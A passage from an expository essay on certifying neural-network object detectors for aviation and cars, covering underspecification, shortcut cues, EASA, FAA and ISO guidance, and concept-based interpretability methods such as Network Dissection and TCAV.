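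### Same recipe, different network

In these cases, something in the data led the model to rely on a bad cue. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that can arise even when nothing in the data favours a bad cue. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good test scores. Which one it produces depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the training images). These models may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

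Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. If the results follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would be about 11 points apart. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. The effect depends on the type of change, since altering the brightness instead gave a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

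They also trained ten networks to recognise diabetic eye disease, again differing only by seed, and tested them on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The networks' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. On each familiar camera, two of the networks had matched confidence to accuracy almost equally well, but on the new one they behaved quite differently from each other. A detector could likewise behave unexpectedly if an airline replaced the camera in an aircraft's nose.

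These networks were all classifiers, so the effect may be larger or smaller in detectors. Larger training sets have not eliminated the problem. D'Amour and colleagues found it in a classifier first trained on 300 million images, and *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) still treats it as a source of false claims in medical imaging.

For certification, this means evidence about a training recipe doesn't automatically apply to the network it produces. Gariel and colleagues recommend keeping records that make training repeatable. These records let an auditor reproduce the same network but don't show whether its seed was lucky.

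### The safety argument

A safety case for the runway detector has to use results on test images to support a claim about the whole operational design domain, including conditions that the test set barely covers. This inference is reasonable if the detector relies on something present throughout the domain, such as the runway's edges, but not if it relies on haze. Detectors of both kinds can get the same test score, so an applicant needs other evidence of which cue the detector uses. The network's internals are an obvious source.

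Markus Borg's two-page abstract "Explainability First!" made an early case for explaining networks in order to argue that they are safe. It appears in the seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019). Borg writes that car engineers make a function safe by understanding which situations lead to dangerous failures and then designing the software to prevent those failures. But they cannot analyse when a deep network will fail to generalise, so he concludes that before anyone can certify such systems, "we first need to find ways to explain why they are safe."

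Borg asks whether engineers should trace a safety requirement to the code, the architecture, the weights or particular training images. He suspects they may need several of these, but offers no method. His abstract doesn't discuss shortcuts, but they make his argument much stronger, because an engineer could not have predicted these failures from the test score.

*Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) tested classifiers on mostly background patches of agricultural images. The classifiers labelled the patches better than chance on six of eight datasets, so the patches contained some usable cue. As in earlier work, the cue could not be identified from the scores. The paper proposes examining the networks' internal features next.

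### What better tests can find

A defender of black-box certification can reply that all these shortcuts also showed up in the models' behaviour. Testers can look for them directly with three kinds of stress test that D'Amour and colleagues describe. The first scores subgroups separately. On the 50 clear images alone, for example, the haze detector finds 10 runways and detector A finds 47. The second uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as images from an inland airport. In the third, testers change one thing in an image, for instance by adding haze to a clear scene, and see whether the box moves.

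*LARD 2.0* (2026), a runway dataset and benchmark, already includes tests of this sort, in which detectors train on images from every source but one, to measure how well they generalise. Engineers can also reduce a detector's weakness without understanding its filters. When Zlotnikov and colleagues added about 11,000 altered images to their YOLO model's training data, it missed 9% to 21% fewer objects in ordinary photographs, depending on the type of alteration.

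For any shortcut that someone already suspects, I would expect little dispute that such tests work.

However, they depend on that suspicion, because somebody must label images as hazy or clear before the clear ones can be scored separately. Methods that judge a model by its worst group have the same limitation. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) describes that group as the cases where the cue and the label disagree. Nobody can pick out those cases without knowing the cue.

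A test aimed at one weakness sometimes exposes another. In *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022) pasted boxes over pedestrians' upper bodies to imitate carried parcels. One of their YOLO networks had learned to detect only lower bodies, so the boxes should have made little difference, but its AP for pedestrians fell from 0.845 to 0.787. The test would not, however, have exposed a network that relied on the kerb to detect pedestrians.

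Testing on a different kind of data requires less foresight. Running the grape detector on maize would have exposed a problem even to someone who had never looked at the box sizes. But this works only if the shortcut fails on the new data. If every source of runway images shows the runway near the centre of the frame, testing on a source left out of training won't reveal that a detector relies on position.

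A single score on the new data can also hide differences between detectors. On COCO-O, a benchmark that includes paintings and sketches, the five detectors in *ContextShift* all lost about 50% of their mean AP. When Zlotnikov and colleagues changed the context in a controlled way, the increase in missed objects ranged from 24% for one detector to 72% for another.

Editing the tag out of a horse picture is an easy test, but for almost a decade nobody had a reason to try it. Lapuschkin and colleagues got the idea by looking at how the model had reached its answer, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* points out that a single image can be enough for this. They then confirmed the shortcut by observing what the classifier did with and without the tag, so they go too far in taking the long delay as clear evidence that analysing a model from its observed behaviour doesn't work.

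People can also miss a shortcut even when they inspect the evidence. The deep network that recognised horses properly used a shortcut for aeroplanes. Engineers had padded the training pictures to make them square by repeating the border pixels, which for aeroplanes usually produced plain strips of blue sky, and the network used these strips. The researchers inspected relevance maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this. They discovered it only when an algorithm grouped similar maps together, and confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

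## What do aviation and road-vehicle rules require about a network's internals?

As of late 2026, no binding rule in aviation or road transport appears to require an applicant to show which features a detector has learned. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest by asking for explanations of trained models in its guidance. But the guidance is not law, and an applicant could follow most of it without examining any of the network's activations.

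### Binding, proposed and advisory

The binding aviation rules are general and older than modern machine learning. An aircraft's systems must perform as intended in the conditions they will meet, and the more serious a failure would be, the less likely it must be. Applicants usually show that software complies by following DO-178C, which doesn't suit learned weights.

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* is the most detailed attempt to fill the gap. Level 1 systems assist a person, while Level 2 systems work with a person as a team and can carry out some actions themselves. EASA published the current second issue in March 2024 and states that it is not yet definitive guidance. Even before the paper's objectives become law, EASA can use it in a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how an applicant will deal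 with an unusual point.

EASA has begun formal rulemaking. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act's section on high-risk systems. That section sets requirements including record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. It also requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output, which is a much weaker requirement than identifying its internal features. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to fit the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation for the agency, places this work in a phase that runs until 2027 and includes a third issue of the concept paper.

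The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE, in the United States, are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983, a process standard for aircraft products that use AI. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Its report on that year still listed the standard as under development (EUROCAE, 2026), and its *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the target for a document of supporting information. Even when finished, the standard would be voluntary. DO-178C became important because authorities accepted it as a way to comply with their rules, and ED-324 would need the same acceptance.

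The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for the agency's own work and sets no technical objectives for applicants. It therefore does not require evidence about a network's internals, but it also does not establish that test results are sufficient. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. The agency intends to start with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can.

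### What EASA wants applicants to explain

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results. It distinguishes the needs of pilots and other users from those of engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. A runway detector that only adds information to a cockpit display needs no special explanations for the pilot, and the existing guidance on displays is enough. But EASA expects to require explanations for engineers and authorities at every level of AI, and how much it requires will depend mainly on how critical the system is.

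Nine objectives cover this second group.

| EASA objective | What the applicant provides | Must someone look inside the network? |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01, EXP-02 | A list of the people who need explanations, and what they need them for | No |
| EXP-03 | Methods that meet those needs | Depends on the method |
| EXP-04, EXP-07 | A measure of confidence in the output, and a check that it is high enough | No |
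| EXP-05 | A check that inputs stay within the operational design domain | No |
| EXP-06 | A check that outputs stay within the specified performance limits | No |
| EXP-08, EXP-09 | Recordings that let investigators reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs | No |

EXP-02 and EXP-03 matter most for learned features. Under EXP-02, the explanations should at least strengthen the link between input and output, help detect bias that remains after training, and support the claim that the network has no unintended behaviours. The haze detector from the previous section would be a problem for all three aims because its boxes follow the haze rather than the runway, its training data caused this, and no requirement calls for it.

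Under EXP-03, the applicant chooses the method and can explain the model as a whole, individual outputs, or both. For the model as a whole, EASA mentions visualising filters and finding the images that activate them most strongly. For individual outputs, it mentions maps of the pixels that influenced the output and "local approximation", which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image. Common versions of local approximation require only changing the image and observing the output. An applicant could therefore satisfy the wording of EXP-03 with black-box evidence, although an authority might not consider this enough for a critical system.

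EASA took these methods from a joint project with Daedalean and describes them as illustrative. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, report that the project aimed partly to identify gaps, "if any", in EASA's assurance process that explanation techniques could fill. EASA's concept paper is more definite about the need, calling explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system and accepting that EASA's development process may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough. But EASA also considers explanations impractical without prior confidence in the model's performance, so they add to testing rather than replace it.

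### Whether good test results would satisfy EASA

Under the concept paper, a high score on a test set would not be enough, but most of the additional evidence required does not concern the network's internals. The applicant must also show that the data are complete and representative, that the model is stable under small disturbances, and that it works in adverse conditions such as fog and snow. Even for conventional software, DO-178C states that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors, as Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*.

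Some of EASA's objectives directly address the weaknesses of test scores. Under LM-11, the applicant analyses how stable the learning algorithm is, and EASA names random initialisation as a possible source of instability. D'Amour and colleagues found this problem when they changed only the random seed. Under LM-16, the applicant evaluates performance across all pairs of parameters in the operational design domain. With ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, there are 45 pairs and 1,125 combinations to cover. If visibility were one of the parameters, the applicant would have to test the haze detector in clear air and would discover its weakness.

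These objectives work only for conditions someone has listed. EASA writes that "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images", and many of the shortcuts in the previous section came from backgrounds. EASA suggests statistical methods for comparing sets of images without listing every background. These methods can show that two datasets differ, but not which differences the detector relies on.

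LM-04 asks for something stronger, a mathematical bound on how much worse the detector might perform on new data than on its training data. One bound in the concept paper is

√[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N],

where N is the number of training images and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. The quantity d, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of models is. For neural networks, it is usually at least comparable to the number of weights. Suppose a very small network has a d of one million and trains on 100 million independent images. With δ at 5%, the bound is about 0.23, so a detector that misses 1% of runways in training could miss 24% in service. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks and lets applicants derive one from a large test set instead. That brings back the sample sizes that Littlewood and Strigini warned about.

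To limit risk while experience with learned components is scarce, EASA will initially accept none that need assurance level A or B, the levels for software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Durand and colleagues' runway detector might still qualify, since they classify a missed runway as only a "major" failure.

If an applicant can't fully meet the learning and explainability objectives, EASA may also accept an additional layer of protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup system. The agency explains that it may not always be possible to open the "AI black box". A guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend could therefore make up for some missing explanations.

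### The dispute over "situation representation"

Valentin and colleagues at Stanford believe that EASA's guidance already calls for evidence about a network's internal features. They identify three monitoring targets in the guidance: the model's input, its output and its "internal situation representation". For the third, they cite objectives HF-01, HF-03 and HF-05, and they take the term to mean the features the network computes between input and output. They studied whether a runway network separates the runway's structure from incidental appearance such as haze.

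Under HF-01, the applicant should design the system "with the ability to build its own individual situation representation." EASA defines this term as a collection of information about the environment, the system and the end user, together with the processing needed to project the situation into the near future. EASA intends it as the machine equivalent of a pilot's situation awareness. A network that finds a runway in a single image has no information about the pilot and makes no forecast, so its activations don't meet this definition.

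EASA likewise suggests that the applicant comply with HF-01 by giving the system access to the relevant parameters for long enough to build an accurate representation, and enough computing power to process them in time. EASA doesn't mention weights, layers or activations here, or ask anyone to monitor the representation once it is built.

HF-03 concerns "shared situation awareness", which a person and a system achieve by exchanging information. The applicant should ensure that the shared picture reflects the user's own and that the system can change its picture when the user asks. For example, a pilot might tell the system that a runway has closed. This seems unlikely to be a requirement about learned features, since the pilot's request would concern the situation and not the network's activations. HF-05 is even further from the Stanford reading, because under it the system should be able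 to recognise when the user has chosen a poor strategy and argue for a better one.

All three objectives are in the human factors chapter, under "Human-AI teaming". According to a note there, the section's objectives apply to Level 2B, at which a person and a system collaborate and adjust their division of work as they go. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot. In the same document, EASA places Daedalean's visual landing system, which uses a network to find runways, at Level 1A because it only gives the pilot extra information. HF-01 and HF-03 would therefore not apply to a runway detector in that role, even if the Stanford team were right about what the objectives mean.

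Valentin and colleagues' reading has some basis. A virtual co-pilot that relied on a runway network could misrepresent the situation because the network had learned the wrong cue, and an authority might reasonably ask about that. But that question would go beyond what the guidance says. The team also writes that the guidance "requires" systems to build and monitor their situation representation, which is too strong for a document that isn't binding.

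The team could have made a better case from other parts of the concept paper. EASA wants its assurance process to open the black box "as much as practicable", and objectives EXP-02 and EXP-03 call for explanations that help rule out unintended behaviour. An analysis of learned features could be a good way to meet both objectives. The mistake about HF-01 doesn't affect the team's experiments, but EASA would treat such an analysis as one acceptable kind of evidence rather than require it from every applicant.

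### What NASA and DEEL would add

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) is a NASA report meant to inform the Federal Aviation Administration and the industry's standards groups. It focuses on networks that train on labelled data and then stay fixed, such as the runway detector. An applicant has to support the claims that such a network contributes correctly to the aircraft's functions and doesn't contribute to aircraft failures.

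They consider six groups of evidence necessary, covering: the requirements; the model's performance, complexity and design; its performance at each stage from training to the final executable version; the implementation; the integration into the aircraft; and the verification of all of these. None of the groups is specifically about what the network has learned, although verification includes formal methods, which prove properties of a model mathematically.

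The report defines evidence as a product of the development process accompanied by a qualitative or quantitative statement of fact that someone can verify. By this standard, a picture of what activates a filter isn't evidence by itself. It might become evidence if the applicant added a claim an inspector could check, such as "this filter responds to runway edges in 95% of test images". Agogino and colleagues don't say how much evidence would be sufficient for a component of a given criticality, so we can't tell from their list whether test results would be enough.

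The white paper by Delseny and colleagues, from the French research project DEEL, lists eight properties that a learned system should have: auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. Specifiability is how correctly and completely engineers can describe the system in requirements, and resilience is the system's ability to keep operating after a fault.

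Explainability is one of eight properties, and tests can support some of the others, especially robustness. The properties also affect one another. The less completely engineers can specify what a runway looks like, the less they can conclude from tests based on that specification, and the more useful it is to know what the network uses to detect one. The white paper presents these properties as research challenges, not as criteria that a detector can pass or fail.

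### Road vehicles

International standards for road vehicles are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, though manufacturers commonly follow them to show good practice. The binding rules focus on how the vehicle behaves. For example, UN Regulation 152 requires an emergency braking system to react to a pedestrian dummy in track tests, whatever features its detector uses to recognise people.

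ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction. Its software part resembles DO-178C. Testing against requirements is not enough, so developers also review the design, measure code coverage, and seek confidence that the software has no unintended functionality. But this additional evidence mostly concerns code, so, as with DO-178C, it reveals little about learned weights. The standard has no specific requirements for explaining learned features.

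ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that occur even though nothing has broken. Developers look for "functional insufficiencies", such as a detector's inability to recognise certain pedestrians, and for the "triggering conditions" that turn them into dangerous behaviour. They also try to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios. If a detector relies on the kerb to find pedestrians, that reliance is the insufficiency, and a person in the middle of a wide road is the triggering condition. Developers who understood the detector's features could identify this scenario before a test driver encountered it. However, ISO 21448 lets developers look for such scenarios by other means instead, including simulation, accident data and long test drives.

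ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies the ideas of both standards to AI. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO issues quickly to meet an urgent need and must later convert into a standard or withdraw. Developers set safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, monitor it in service and combine the evidence in an assurance argument, similar to a safety case. Explainability can be part of that argument, but developers don't have to use any particular method for examining a network's internals. A manufacturer could rely mainly on black-box tests if it could justify that they were sufficient, though the shortcuts described in the previous section make this harder.

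### Unintended function in learned features

The requirement to exclude unintended functions could be the strongest reason to consider learned features in certification. In the concept paper, EASA first expects applicants to check that their tests cover the requirements and the operational design domain. EASA adds in a note that EXP-02 and EXP-03 also reinforce the absence of unintended function, but doesn't explain how a statement about a feature would help show that absence.

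Interpreting "unintended function" to include any feature absent from the requirements would rule out every neural network, because nobody specifies the features in advance. The wheel filters that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found in a bicycle detector would count against the detector, although they probably help it find bicycles.

It makes more sense to judge a feature by its effect on the output. The test could be the requirement from the first section that parts not needed for the intended behaviour have no unacceptable effect on safety. A haze feature would pass if it only helped the network compensate for low contrast, but fail if it made the network draw boxes around haze. To apply the test, an engineer has to identify the feature, judge whether the network needs it to find runways, and measure its effect on the boxes.

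NASA's handbook gives four possible explanations for code that no test has reached, and an authority could adapt them to features that nobody expected.

| Explanation for unreached code | Example of a learned feature | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement is missing | The network uses approach lights, which the requirements don't mention | Decide whether to allow this, and test with the lights off |
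| A test is missing | Haze raises the runway score, and few test images are clear | Test in clear air, and retrain if the detector fails |
| The code is dead | A feature has no effect on any box | Show this throughout the domain, or remove the feature |
| The code is for another configuration | A feature responds to snow, but the approval excludes snow | Show that the feature has no harmful effect in the approved conditions |

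The comparison with code is limited because engineers have no complete list of a network's features to check. It is also harder to tell whether a test has exercised a feature than whether it has executed a line of code, since a feature can be weakly active in thousands of images and influence the output in only a few.

A detector can also have an unintended function even when every feature it uses is intended. Long straight edges and grey paved surfaces are useful for detecting runways, but motorways have both. An inspector could approve each feature separately, and the detector might still draw a box around a motorway.

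## How can a detector's features be matched to concepts that people have named?

An engineer who suspects that a runway detector relies on haze can look at what its filters respond to. Feature visualisation turns activations or filters into pictures that a person can interpret. At NASA's Langley Research Center, Dolph, Tran and Allen tried it on aircraft images as part of a project to find a basis for certifying autonomous systems, described in *Towards Explainability of UAV-Based Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification*. They hoped to find features in a network's hidden layers that matched an airplane's parts, such as its wings, engines and landing gear. The system could then give the part names to a human teammate along with its answer.

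### Pictures of an airliner

The team had already worked with a Faster R-CNN detector on a small drone, but here they visualised Inception, a standard image classifier. They gave it a photograph of an airliner and made three kinds of picture.

The simplest kind of visualization shows the activations themselves. In the first layer, the team could make out edges and contours. In the third, the aircraft's outline was still visible, but it was harder to tell which shapes or textures the filters responded to. Near the end of the network, the team could explain almost nothing in the pictures.

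Deconvolution runs a layer's activations backwards through the network to show which parts of the photograph produced them. For the same late layer, this gave recognisable pictures, with one emphasising the right wing, another the cockpit and another the left wing. Just before the output, nearly every picture showed the whole aircraft.

DeepDream changes the photograph in small steps to strengthen a chosen activation. When the team chose the "airship" output, pieces of airship appeared in the picture of the airliner. They suggest that this method could expose a shortcut. If a network had only seen aircraft on runways, strengthening its "airplane" output might make runways appear. They didn't try this on such a network.

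The wing and cockpit pictures are close to what the team had hoped for, but one photograph can't show that a neuron responds to wings in general. A neuron that responds to any bright diagonal edge would also have emphasised the wing. Distinguishing the two would require marking the wings in many photographs and counting how often the neuron responds to them and how often to something else. Without that count, the pictures don't meet Agogino and colleagues' standard for evidence, but they can suggest what to check. In drone footage, for instance, a detector labelled a trailer as a truck, and Dolph and colleagues guessed that the boxy shape caused the error.

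### Scoring one filter against one concept

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, does the counting. It needs images in which people have outlined each concept, so that a mask marks every pixel belonging to a wheel, for example. Bau's team compiled a set called Broden, with labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. The procedure for one filter is:

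1. Run the network on all the images and record the filter's activation maps.
2. Set a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold as active.
4. Lay the active pixels over the concept's masks and compute the IoU, this time with pixels instead of boxes.
5. Repeat for every concept, and label the filter with the best match if the score is high enough.

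Suppose a filter has 400 active pixels, the wheel mask has 500, and they share 180. Together they cover 400 + 500 − 180 = 720 pixels, so the IoU is 180/720, or 0.25. Only 45% of the active pixels lie on the wheel, and the filter misses 64% of the wheel's area.

An IoU of 0.25 would be poor for a box, but it is high for a single filter. Bau's team accepted matches above 0.04. Scores are low partly because of the threshold, which makes about 0.5% of all pixels active whatever the concept. If wheels cover 5% of the pixels in the image set, even a filter that is never active outside a wheel can reach an IoU of at most 0.5/5, or 0.1. (The method adds up the pixels over all the images before dividing, so activity in images without wheels also lowers the score.)

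Bau and colleagues found filters that matched objects and object parts in networks trained only to classify whole images. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues similarly found wheel filters in a bicycle detector. But Network Dissection checks only one filter at a time.

### Concepts spread over many filters

Suppose two filters, A and B, both respond to runway edges, but A also responds to motorway barriers and B to hedges. Their activations are (3, 3) at a runway edge, (4, 0) at a barrier and (0, 4) at a hedge. No threshold on A alone can pick out runway edges, because A is more active at the barrier, and B has the same problem with the hedge. A threshold on their sum can, because the sum is 6 at the runway edge and 4 at the other two.

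Two methods published in 2018, Net2Vec and TCAV (short for "testing with concept activation vectors"), find such combinations automatically. An engineer collects activation vectors from examples with and without the concept, then fits a linear model that separates them:

score = w · a + b.

Here a is the activation vector, w contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The model predicts that the concept is present when the score is above zero. In the example, w = (1, 1) and b = −5 would work. The vector w, called the concept vector, is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups and points to the side with the concept.

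The model that predicts a concept from the network's activations has to be simple, or its success won't show that the network represents the concept. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* that the image already contains enough information to recognise the concept, or people couldn't have labelled it. A powerful model could therefore find runway edges in the raw pixels, or in the activations of a network that had merely copied its input. A linear model can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so if it succeeds, the network has probably done most of the processing needed to recognise the concept.

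Net2Vec applies the same small model at every position of the feature map to produce a rough mask of where the concept is, which engineers can score by IoU. TCAV uses the layer's whole output and predicts only whether the image contains the concept. For a layer with 256 filters on a 50 by 50 grid, the Net2Vec model has 257 parameters, while the TCAV model has 640,001. Net2Vec suits detectors better because the images they process often contain several objects, and the location of each object matters.

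TCAV also measures whether the network's output is sensitive to the concept. Let g(x) be the activations for image x at the chosen layer, and let hₖ be the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for class k. The sensitivity is the slope of that score in the direction of the concept vector v:

S(x) = ∇hₖ(g(x)) · v.

Suppose that in one image, a small increase in filter A would raise the runway score by 0.2 per unit, and a small increase in filter B would lower it by 0.3 per unit. With v = (1, 1), the sensitivity is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so slightly more of the concept would lower the runway score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity. If the sensitivity is positive in 170 of 200 runway images, the TCAV score is 0.85.

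The TCAV score counts only the sign of a concept's effect in each image, so a concept with a tiny positive effect in every image gets 1.0. A meaningless direction can also produce a high score by chance, so TCAV includes a comparison with vectors trained on random images. For a detector, the engineer must also decide which candidate box's score to use.

### Body parts in pedestrian detectors

Gesina Schwalbe (2022) adapted these methods to object detectors in her doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, which she wrote while working for the car supplier Continental. Her main example is a pedestrian detector that can trigger emergency braking. Some natural safety requirements for it, such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle", concern things that it doesn't output. If a parked car hides everything but a person's face, a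 detector that has learned nothing about faces may miss the person. To check this requirement, an engineer first has to find out whether the detector represents eyes.

*Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) starts from Net2Vec, whose average IoU for parts of objects was below 0.05. A model that marked every pixel as the concept could do as well. Net2Vec also used Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold, which is impractical for a large detector because it requires holding the activations for all the images in memory at once. Dropping the threshold made no noticeable difference, and Schwalbe got much better results by changing how the linear models train.

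She also needed labels, which she made from the dots that COCO provides at people's joints and facial features. She drew lines between the dots for arms and legs, and placed discs on the eyes, on the wrists for hands, and on the ankles for feet. The thickness of the lines depended on the person's estimated height in the image. These masks are easy to make but crude, so a concept model that outlined an arm perfectly would lose points when scored against them.

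The table gives the IoU in the best layer of each of two detectors. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN by also outlining each object, and EfficientDet D1 is a single-stage detector. The first figure in each cell uses the cut-off that worked best on validation images, and the one in brackets uses a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

| Body part | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.44 (0.42) | 0.34 (0.30) |
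| Arm | 0.33 (0.25) | 0.31 (0.24) |
| Leg | 0.33 (0.26) | 0.31 (0.25) |
| Ankle | 0.21 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.06) |
| Wrist | 0.18 (0.12) | 0.15 (0.07) |

With the best cut-off, all five body parts score well above 0.05, the most that marking every pixel can achieve, so both detectors have learned something about body parts from boxes and outlines of whole people. Schwalbe suggests that hands and feet score badly in small networks because the labels are noisy and IoU penalizes errors more heavily on small masks. This can't be the whole explanation, because she marked eyes with discs of the same relative size and eyes scored highest.

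Body parts were generally easier to find in the later layers. The thesis also concludes that small parts tend to appear in earlier layers than large ones, but the evidence is mixed. In both detectors, the best layer for the wrist was the same as for the arm and later than for the leg. An inspector would therefore have to search several layers for each concept.

This can be harder still in a small network. In a traffic-sign classifier with four convolutional layers, Schwalbe found that no single position in the third layer covered enough of the sign to distinguish a "3" from a "5". The linear model worked only when its input was a block of neighbouring positions.

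Concept vectors can also be compared with each other. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two training runs for the same concept can give noticeably different vectors, so Schwalbe scaled the vectors from several runs to the same length and averaged them. (TCAV discards a concept if its vectors vary too much.)

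In Mask R-CNN and two classifiers, the features for hands were most similar to those for arms, and the features for feet to those for legs, while the features for eyes differed most from the rest. An engineer could therefore require a detector to represent limbs as more similar to each other than to eyes. But this result is partly built into the labels, because the line that labels an arm ends at the wrist dot that labels the hand, so the two masks share pixels.

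Schwalbe also proposes that a detector with better concept scores is a better detector. She compared two copies of SSD, an older single-stage design, one trained on computer-generated street scenes and the other on real ones. The first copy's concept scores were 1.2 to 1.7 times as high as the second's, depending on the body part. However, the thesis reports an average precision about 1.5 times as high for the second, which would mean that the detector with lower concept scores was the better one. Either a label in the thesis is wrong or the result contradicts the claim, and two detectors would be too few to establish the claim in any case.

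### The same leg at different distances

A braking system has to recognise people near and far. If a detector represented distant legs differently from close ones, good results at one distance would be weaker evidence of good results at the other. Schwalbe therefore tested whether one concept vector works for every size.

She estimated each person's height in the image from the distances between their joints, assuming standard body proportions. Perspective can make a limb look shorter, so she used the largest of the available estimates. This worked for about 46% of the people labelled in COCO. She sorted these people into three groups by their height relative to the image: "far" (0.2 to 0.38), "middle" (0.38 to 0.71) and "close" (0.71 to 1.33). A value above 1 means that part of the person is outside the frame. Each group had more than 10,000 training examples of each body part.

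In one experiment, Schwalbe trained the concept models for Mask R-CNN and two classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, on people of all sizes and tested them on each size group separately. The scores differed between groups, but by no more than she expected given that IoU penalizes errors more heavily on small masks. This is fairly weak evidence, because the experiment doesn't separate that effect from a real weakness at long range, which would also lower the scores for small people.

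In another experiment, she trained a separate model for each size group. These specialised models sometimes did worse on their own group than the general model did. They should have done better if the networks represented each size differently, so the networks seem to share at least part of their representation across sizes. In the layers that worked best, the specialised models' vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the general model's vector, and the vectors for distant people differed from it most. Unrelated vectors with hundreds of entries would have a cosine similarity near zero, so 0.7 is a strong similarity, but it still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

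Schwalbe concludes that the representation of body parts is mostly independent of size. This conclusion is reasonable for the two classifiers, but for the detector it depends on the weaker experiment, because she didn't train specialised models for Mask R-CNN.

The experiments also left out the smallest people. The lower limit of the "far" group was a person who fills a fifth of the image's height. With a camera that covers 40 degrees vertically, a person 1.7 metres tall appears that size at a distance of about 12 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs roughly that distance to stop on a dry road even if it brakes fully at once, so a system with this camera would have to detect people smaller than any in the experiments to brake in time. A manufacturer would need to repeat the experiments with images from its own camera.

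The thesis then uses concept models to check logical rules about a detector's output. These checks depend on finding the concepts reliably.

### Which direction is the concept?

More recent work often computes concept vectors more simply. *FastCAV* (2025) aims to reduce the computation they require, and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes the shortcut of subtracting the average activation vector of random examples from that of examples with the concept. *ConEx* (2026) instead subtracts the average of examples of other concepts, and cites earlier work in which such differences were less affected by disturbances than vectors from a trained classifier.

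In the example with the barrier and the hedge, both methods give the same vector. The average with the concept is (3, 3) and the average without it is (2, 2), so the difference is (1, 1), the same as the weights. But the methods can give different vectors. Suppose filter A responds to runway edges and to haze, while filter B responds only to haze. To find edges in any weather, a linear classifier subtracts B from A, so its vector is (1, −1). Adding a runway edge to the image changes only A, so the activations move in the direction (1, 0). The difference of averages gives this second vector if haze is equally common in both sets of examples.

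The choice of direction affects the conclusion. If the runway score depends only on haze, which only B represents, its sensitivity along (1, 0) is zero, correctly indicating that edges have no effect. Along (1, −1) the sensitivity is negative, and an inspector might wrongly conclude that runway edges make the detector less confident. The direction that best decodes a concept from the activations may therefore differ from the one in which the network encodes it. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learns the two directions as a pair.

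A single vector may also be too simple to represent a concept. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) fits a separate vector for each image and finds that a concept can split into sub-concepts and overlap with other concepts. Runway edges by day and runway lights at night might be two sub-concepts, and their average might represent neither well. Other successors include *CE-FAM* (2025), which represents each concept as a weighted combination of activation maps so that every concept corresponds to a region of the image, and *α-TCAV* (2026), which proposes a unified framework for TCAV's tests.

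### When the concept model takes a shortcut

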